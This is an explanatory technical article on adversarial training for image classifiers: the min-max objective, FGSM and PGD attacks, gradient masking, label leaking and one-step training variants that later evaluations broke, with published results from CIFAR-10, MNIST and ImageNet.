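# Adversarial training variants that were later broken

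## How adversarial training works and what it means to break it

Adversarial training is a way of making machine learning models, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. An ordinary classifier can label nearly every picture in a test set correctly and still mislabel one whose pixels someone has deliberately altered slightly. Such an input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, classified it as a gibbon with high confidence (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

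Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. At each step, the training program alters images to fool the current model, then trains the model to label them correctly. Researchers have proposed many versions since 2014. The version that became standard has kept most of its measured robustness under years of stronger attacks. Many of the others took less compute or had better reported scores, but their robustness did not hold up in stronger tests.

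### What the attacker may do

Whether a defense works depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker it has to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to cause any wrong label, though some attackers want a particular one. The capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a color scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far larger change that the digits can tolerate because they are nearly black and white.

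A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack doesn't need them. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target, which often works because different models tend to fail on the same inputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that people designing a defense should assume the attacker knows everything about how it works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

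They also insist that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. If a defense is claimed to resist changes up to a certain total size, fooling it with a different kind of change is useful to know about but doesn't disprove the claim. Per-pixel budgets describe real attackers poorly, since a real attacker can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues defend these budgets as a minimum, because a model that fails under small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail under looser rules too.

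A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which most people now write it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

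θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label.

In the formula's inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that most raises a given model's loss on a given image. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If training could drive the whole expression to nearly zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model, whatever method an attacker used to search for one.

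That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network. Every practical method instead uses an attack that approximates the true maximum. When the attack is weak, a low training loss shows only that the model handles the examples that attack produces, and many of the broken variants failed for this reason.

The outer problem is easier to handle. The training program finds a perturbation, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this step by showing that, for smooth functions and exact maximizers, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks have kinks and the attacks return only approximate maximizers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In experiments, however, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples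 fell steadily during training.

### One step or many

The cheapest way to attack the inner problem is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

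A short calculation shows when this is the best possible move. Write gᵢ for the entries of the gradient and replace the loss near x by a straight-line approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each pixel value contributes its own term gᵢδᵢ, and the budget limits each δᵢ separately, so an attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. The largest value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, reached at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Choosing every δᵢ this way gives the FGSM perturbation, and the total gain is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. If the loss is linear within the budget, the approximation is an equality, so FGSM solves the inner problem exactly.

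The same sum shows why invisible changes raise the loss so much. With n pixel values and an average slope of m, the loss rises by εmn. This grows with n as images get bigger, even though the budget ε stays the same.

FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, because the classifier's loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25.

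Deep networks with the usual units, such as ReLUs, however, are linear only within separate regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its FGSM counterpart generally lie in different regions. The networks in that study were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. So in a deep network, FGSM uses the slope at one point to extrapolate over a distance where the slope may have changed.

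Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by measuring the slope again and again:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step has a small size α. The operation Π keeps the result inside the budget by clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. A careful evaluator repeats it from several such points and keeps the worst outcome. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

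Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training, which needs one gradient computation per batch of images. FGSM training needs a second to build the perturbation, so an epoch (one pass through the data) takes as much computation as two standard ones. PGD training needs an extra gradient for every attack step, so seven-step PGD needs eight per batch. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed both kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with the same accelerations. Training took about 12 minutes with a one-step attack from a random start and about 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. That saving explains why people kept returning to one-step methods and why the failures of these methods matter. In the same experiments, plain FGSM training, which starts at the unaltered image, ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Researchers call this collapse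 catastrophic overfitting.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model trained against PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks, because those attacks would not find much worse points than PGD does. They based this on experiments with the inner problem. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different places, far apart from one another, but the loss at those places was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This evidence is empirical and covers only the networks they examined. As they acknowledge, it does not rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss. A new loss function or an added layer can change the loss landscape, and the argument then has to be made again.

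### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al.) notes that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore estimate it by running an attack and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fools the model on an image, the model is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

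The measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model depends heavily on the attack. Every row uses the same weights and the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Transfer: 7-step PGD computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Transfer: 7-step PGD computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
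| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by ten points. Restarts also matter. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step run to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Testing with the attack used in training is even riskier, because a model can adapt to the peculiarities of that attack. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM training cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. This result is correct, but it is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators never to use FGSM alone and to run several different kinds of attack. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, which is a stricter test than averaging the model's accuracy across attacks.

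Certified methods instead prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget for a given image, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. That bound is often far below the true value for networks not trained for certification, so the figures for adversarial training nearly always come from attacks.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD follows gradients to find adversarial examples, so a defense can make it fail by making the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for models without useful gradients and shows that transfer attacks still work against them, because the attacker computes gradients on a substitute model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it more geometrically, as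 the gradient at an image not pointing usefully toward the nearest adversarial examples. The loss surface around the image may be jagged, flat because the model's outputs have saturated, or sloped in the wrong direction.

Masking can be deliberate, but more often it is an accident that the designers take for success. It leaves traces, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five of them:

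- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than white-box ones.
- Some images survive even when the budget has no limit, although an attacker who can change everything should always win.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

None of these signs can appear when an attack is working properly. But Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not catch every case, so their absence doesn't prove that the attack is working.

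The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defense after its designers have fixed every detail. The evaluator asks why standard attacks might fail against that defense and changes the loss, the starting points or the gradient computation accordingly. By 2020 almost every new defense came with an evaluation described as adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented them all using only well-known tools. Often the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The quality of an adaptive evaluation therefore depends on the effort put into the attack, and the accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on the defense's true robustness.

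### The record of PGD adversarial training

The contrast between PGD adversarial training and its rivals became clear in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design.

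The attackers sorted the causes of unreliable gradients into three kinds and built a countermeasure for each. Some defenses contained an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding. The attackers kept the operation when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defenses were randomized, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The rest used a long chain of computations that made gradients vanish or explode. The attackers got around this with a substitute gradient or a change of variables.

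| Defense | Data and budget | Masked gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a string of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | yes | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | yes | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches | ImageNet, limit on average change | yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (random removal of neurons) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | yes | 0% |
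| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model "purifies" the image) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (similar, with another generative model) | MNIST, limit on average change | yes | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | no | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | no | 15% |

A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defenses with masked gradients as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not reduce the accuracy of PGD adversarial training under attack below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

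Cascade adversarial training, in the last row, reuses adversarial examples from an earlier model and adds one-step examples of its own, which take little compute to generate. It also survived, in the sense that its stated accuracy was correct, but it was a weak defense. Its accuracy was about 15% at a budget where PGD adversarial training kept more than 70%.

Later evidence supports the 2018 verdict. In 2020, Wong and colleagues retrained a network with seven-step PGD and attacked it with 50 steps and ten restarts, a harder test than the original. The network kept 50.69% accuracy under this attack, though the network and training schedule differed from the original ones. In 2021, Croce and colleagues named the original PGD-trained models among the few defenses that had withstood many thorough evaluations.

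Their own project, RobustBench, is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records any lower score that another attack achieves. It has become the field's main register of adversarially trained models. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), which takes its adversarially trained models from RobustBench, counts 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the leader in June 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Size has mattered from the start. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could learn nothing and give every image the same label, whereas wider ones became more accurate and more robust.

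### Three meanings of "broken"

Researchers call a defense broken when an attack within its threat model reduces its accuracy to well below the published figure. Broken defenses vary considerably in how much robustness they retain.

A break may reduce a defense's robustness to about zero, which means the defense gave essentially no protection against a determined attacker. Athalye and colleagues reduced the robustness of thermometer encoding by itself to 0% on CIFAR-10, where its designers had measured 50%. Defenses that include adversarial training can also fail this badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network whose activation function keeps only the largest signals in each layer, and its accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 0.16%.

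In other cases accuracy falls to roughly the level of plain PGD adversarial training. The model is still robust, but only because of the adversarial training, and the new component adds nothing. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend combined with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than the classifier alone. An added component can also reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% for PGD adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained the model against their own attack, which worked poorly on the encoding, so the model was never trained on stronger adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern in many of the combined defenses they tested.

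In the mildest cases, a stronger attack lowers a model's robustness score but leaves it above the PGD baseline. Croce and colleagues mention models by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, which were among the best of their time. Adding another attack to AutoAttack sometimes lowered their scores slightly. In those cases the published score needed correcting, but the model was still an improvement over older ones.

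Telling these outcomes apart requires a fair baseline. The accuracy of PGD adversarial training under attack depends on the size of the network, the training schedule and the amount of data, and the runs described above range from 45.8% to 50.69% on CIFAR-10. A variant that scores 48% under a strong attack may therefore be two points better or worse than PGD training. Finding out which requires a PGD-trained model with the same network and data, tested under the same attack.

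## Label leaking: adversarial examples that reveal the correct class

The earliest adversarial training, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, mixed clean images with adversarial examples from a slow optimization method, which made extensive experiments difficult. FGSM made the approach practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 to train a network for MNIST, minimizing an equal mix of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM counterpart:

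$$\tilde{L}(\theta,x,y)=\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues stressed the gain in clean accuracy, with test error falling from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Test error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same wide network without adversarial training. They made a weaker claim about robustness, calling the model "somewhat resistant". It still misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 81.4% in those mistakes.

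Control networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. So the improvement from adversarial training came from the direction of the FGSM perturbation, not only its size. But the improvement was measured with the same attack used in training, and this kind of test gave an absurd result on a larger dataset.

### One-step training on ImageNet

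Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches of 32 images, 16 of which they replaced with adversarial versions. Each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean one. Networks trained with a single budget became robust only to that budget, so the researchers drew a new budget for each image, between 0 and 16 steps on the 255-step color scale, with small budgets more likely.

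They compared several one-step attacks. FGSM raises the loss for the true label. An attack they called "step l.l." instead moves the image toward the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$\delta=-\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

The table shows the accuracy of two networks, each tested with the attack it was trained on.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
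|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was about ten points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so FGSM was helping the network classify them. No competent attack can produce this result, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking and defined it for single images. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) use the term more loosely in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, applying it whenever accuracy is higher on larger perturbations than on smaller ones. By that standard, even the least-likely row above shows slight leaking, since accuracy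 rises by 0.6 points between budgets of 2 and 8.

### How the label gets into the image

FGSM needs the true label to compute the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y$$

where z_k is the network's raw score for class k and p_k is the probability it gives that class. Only the last term depends on the true label y, so a different label gives a different gradient. Because FGSM uses only the signs, it adds a pattern of full strength ε to the image even when the network is confident and the gradient is tiny. The training program pairs this image with the same label that produced the pattern, which gives the network two ways to lower its loss. It can learn to recognize the object despite the perturbation, or it can learn which patterns go with which labels. Kurakin and colleagues believe that leaking occurs because the transformation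 is simple and predictable enough for the network to recognize.

An invented example with two classes, cats and dogs, shows how this can work. Let the network output one score s, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". With only two classes, the FGSM patterns for the two labels are exact opposites. Suppose that for every clean image, s rises when a faint checkerboard is added. FGSM then subtracts the checkerboard from every cat picture and adds it to every dog picture. Write t for the amount of checkerboard, from −1 to 1 as a fraction of the budget, and a for the score of the clean image. Training might arrive at this function:

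$$s=a+t-3t^3$$

Near t = 0 the score still rises with t, so FGSM still sets t = −1 for cats. But at t = −1 the score is a + 2, which makes the network more confident that the picture is a cat. For dogs, t = 1 gives a − 2, which also shifts the score toward the correct answer.

Take a cat picture with a = −1, which the network misclassifies as a dog. FGSM with the true label raises its score to 1, so the network classifies it correctly as a cat. FGSM with the predicted label, "dog", lowers the score to −3, and the picture stays misclassified. This picture meets the definition of a leaked label when the attack uses the true label, and enough pictures like it will push accuracy under that attack above clean accuracy.

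An attack with smaller steps does better. Suppose the network correctly classifies a cat picture with a = 0.1. A step of a quarter of the budget lowers the score to about −0.10, so the network calls it a dog. The next step raises the score to about −0.03, which is still a dog. The slope has reversed at this point, so the attack returns to the previous point instead of continuing to t = −1. Kurakin and colleagues found that leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably, they wrote, because these attacks give more varied and less predictable results. Mądry and colleagues similarly attributed leaking to the "very restricted set" of examples that FGSM produces. They added that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at small budgets, where the loss is often nearly linear and FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD.

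The reversal in the invented example also occurs in real networks. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) compared the gradient at a clean CIFAR-10 image with the gradient at its FGSM version. In a network trained on one-step examples, the correlation between the two became slightly negative at budgets between about 1 and 3. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss, which Na and colleagues suggest as a possible cause of label leaking. This fits the pattern-recognition account, because if a network uses the full-strength pattern as a clue to the correct class, its loss must start to fall at some point before the pattern reaches full strength.

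He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether the perturbation alone can determine the predicted class. They took FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks that had lost their robustness to PGD and gave each image a random label. They then computed the FGSM perturbation from that false label and checked how often the network predicted it. Chance agreement is 10%, and a working attack should push it lower. Agreement rose above 90% in the network trained at a perturbation budget of 16/255. It reached only about 40% at 8/255, so that network's predictions still depended considerably on the image itself.

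He and colleagues also traced much of the effect to one channel in the network's first layer. A network trained at 8/255 had 99.3% accuracy on FGSM images and 75.9% on clean ones. When they removed one of the layer's 64 channels, FGSM accuracy fell by 86.3 points, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the patterns that reveal the class to the triggers that attackers plant in training data.

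### Why it went unnoticed on MNIST

Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST classifier. It peaked at 79 of 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3. FGSM caused many more errors than the leaks corrected, so error under attack stayed above clean error at every budget they list, from 0.05 to 0.5, and the leaking was not apparent from the error rates.

Label leaking is also harder to detect on MNIST, because a network that classifies more than 99% of clean digits correctly can gain less than one percentage point from leaked labels. On ImageNet, the network misclassified almost a quarter of the clean images, and FGSM could reveal the correct label of each one. Adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy therefore proves that an attack has failed, but lower adversarial accuracy does not rule out leaking.

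### Changing the label in the attack

Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the true label, such as FGSM with the network's own predicted label. These attacks prevent label leaking because a perturbation computed only from the image and the weights cannot add information about the correct class.

For training, they compared several choices on ImageNet. The table gives a selection, measured with ordinary FGSM after 90,000 training steps.

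| Training examples | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Step toward a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Step toward the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Random signs (noise) | 76.5% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Training with the predicted label gained only about three points over no adversarial training. Training with a random class or the least likely class did far better, and it did not inflate scores the way true-label training did. Kurakin and colleagues recommended both options and used the least likely class for their final models.

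Replacing the label removed the impossible scores, but those models were still not robust to multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked one with an iterative version of the least-likely attack, which takes many steps of size 1. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training. At a budget of 2, the figures were 29.1% and 23.3%. Under iterative FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget.

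Kurakin and colleagues reported these results themselves and said that one-step training does not give robustness to iterative attacks. They also tried training on iterative examples, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) traced the weakness to a degenerate minimum, in which the network lowers its training loss by making the one-step attack ineffective. The paper found this minimum even in MNIST networks trained with predicted labels to avoid leaking.

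On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network trained only on least-likely examples still classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, even though its training attack never used the true label. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at a budget of 16, but only 9.2% under iterative FGSM at a budget of 4. Na and colleagues, who trained the network, found that the gradients at least-likely and FGSM examples resemble each other, so what a network learns from one attack carries over to the other. With only two classes, moving away from "cat" is the same as moving toward "dog", so the two attacks produce the same perturbation for every image the network classifies correctly.

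### Random starts matter more than the target

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) separated the choice of label from the use of a random start, where the one-step attack begins at a random point within the budget. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, using each of three attacks with and without a random start. The attacks were FGSM, one targeting the least likely class, and one targeting the "most confusing" class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. Both test attacks in the table start from the unaltered image.

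| Training attack | Random start in training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true label | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, true label | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

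Without a random start, the FGSM and least-likely networks both leaked labels and had no robustness to PGD. The network trained with the most confusing class avoided both problems. With a random start, none of the three networks leaked labels, and even the one trained with the true label kept 46.4% accuracy, so using the true label does not by itself ruin one-step training.

Without label leaking, the least likely class was the worst choice of target. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the weakness of the attack, since a small change can seldom turn an image into something that looks very different. The network trained on FGSM with a random start was 75.5% accurate under a least-likely attack, but only about 55% accurate under either FGSM or the most-confusing attack. Vivek and colleagues also found FGSM stronger than least-likely and random-class attacks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,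 so they kept the true label in their own training.

The two best networks in the table had real robustness, but less than PGD training gives. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 43.4% for the most confusing class with a random start and 42.9% for FGSM with a random start, compared with 47.6% for Wang and Zhang's own copy of Mądry and colleagues' model. Even with the repair, Wang and Zhang again saw label leaking and gradient masking on CIFAR-10 at training budgets of 12 or 16. On ImageNet at a budget of 16, they switched from one-step training to two steps of 8 because both problems were so severe.

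## Gradient masking in models trained on one-step attacks

Removing the true label from the attack stopped label leaking on ImageNet, but multi-step attacks still defeated the resulting network. Tramèr and colleagues traced this weakness to a degenerate minimum of the training objective and proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes many of its adversarial examples from other networks. The method worked well against the transfer attacks of its time.

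### Two minima of the same objective

One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max objective with the FGSM perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_F(\theta),\,y)\big],\qquad \delta_F(\theta)=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues observed that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize this in two very different ways. The first is real robustness, where no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss:

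$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_F(\theta),\,y)\ \approx\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \approx\ 0$$

The second is the degenerate minimum. FGSM finds a point with a low loss, although the loss is far higher elsewhere within the budget:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_F(\theta),\,y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Training measures only the left-hand side, which can be close to zero for both robust and degenerate networks, so the training loss can't be used to distinguish them.

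The degenerate minimum is possible because the weights θ determine both how the network classifies a perturbed image and, through the gradient, which perturbation FGSM produces. If the loss curves sharply near an image, the gradient there may point toward a harmless perturbation.

Training doesn't directly optimize for such bends, since it holds each perturbation fixed while it updates the weights. But it lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM returns. Once the gradient points away from the harmful perturbations, they disappear from the training data, and the objective no longer corrects the network's mistakes on them. PGD also depends on the weights, but it measures the slope at many points, so a bend close to the original image is less likely to steer it away from harmful perturbations.

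Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### An example with one pixel

The following invented example shows the degenerate minimum in one dimension. An image has a single pixel value, which an attacker may change by up to 8 in either direction. The network's loss depends on the change as follows:

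| Change | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.2 |

The loss has a slope of +0.1 at zero. To the right it soon flattens out and reaches only 0.2. To the left it falls until −1, then climbs in a straight line to 4. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 0.2 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 82%, and a loss of 4 means about 2%.

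FGSM follows the positive slope at zero and moves the pixel to +8, where the network is still correct. The worst perturbation, at −8, has 20 times the loss, but FGSM training never uses it. Extra gradient steps from the original image don't help either, because two steps of 4 lead to +4 and then to +8.

A random first step can get past the bend in the loss. Suppose the attacker first moves the pixel by 4 in a random direction and then takes a gradient step of 4. From −4, the loss rises to the left, so the gradient step reaches −8 and the attack succeeds. From +4, the gradient step leads to +8 and the attack fails. Each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, so the chance that five attempts all fail is 1 in 32.

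Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack for real images as R+FGSM:

$$x'=x+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z),\quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

Here z is random noise with one entry per pixel value. The first step moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, and the gradient step uses the rest of the budget. Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient computation.

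### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained in 2016 on one-step attacks toward the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that the network should also resist transfer attacks, because it resisted one-step attacks and multi-step attacks seldom transferred between networks. Tramèr and colleagues also trained an Inception ResNet v2 network in the same way.

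The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images at a budget of 16/256. Every attack targets the least likely class. The "transferred" row gives the error rate for the most successful of the one-step attacks computed on four other networks.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
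| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The white-box one-step attack raises the adversarially trained Inception v3's error only slightly, from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. One-step attacks computed on other networks raise it to as much as 36.3%, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. On ordinary networks, the white-box attack is much stronger than the transferred attacks, as expected.

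The last two rows give stronger evidence of masking. Both attacks end with a gradient step, but one starts with a random step and the other with another gradient step. Starting with the gradient causes more errors on the ordinary Inception v3 (86.3% against 80.0%) but fewer on the adversarially trained one (58.3% against 64.8%). So near the original images, the adversarially trained network's gradient is a worse guide to adversarial examples than a random direction.

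The trained Inception ResNet v2 doesn't show this reversal, since two gradient steps still beat the random start by about four points. But transferred attacks beat the white-box one-step attack, so its gradients are also misleading. A random first step also makes the one-step attack stronger on every ordinary network tested, which suggests the loss is somewhat rough near the data even without adversarial training.

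Other measurements support the same explanation. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss under the one-step attack with the highest loss that an iterative attack found. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on average for the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the version trained on one-step attacks. They also measured the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, where the two perturbations were therefore nearly perpendicular.

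One-step attacks failed on the trained network because the gradient near the images did not point toward the perturbations that raise the loss most. The loss was still steep there, and the average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the trained one. This rules out a flat loss, which can also make one-step attacks fail but would have brought the gradient close to zero.

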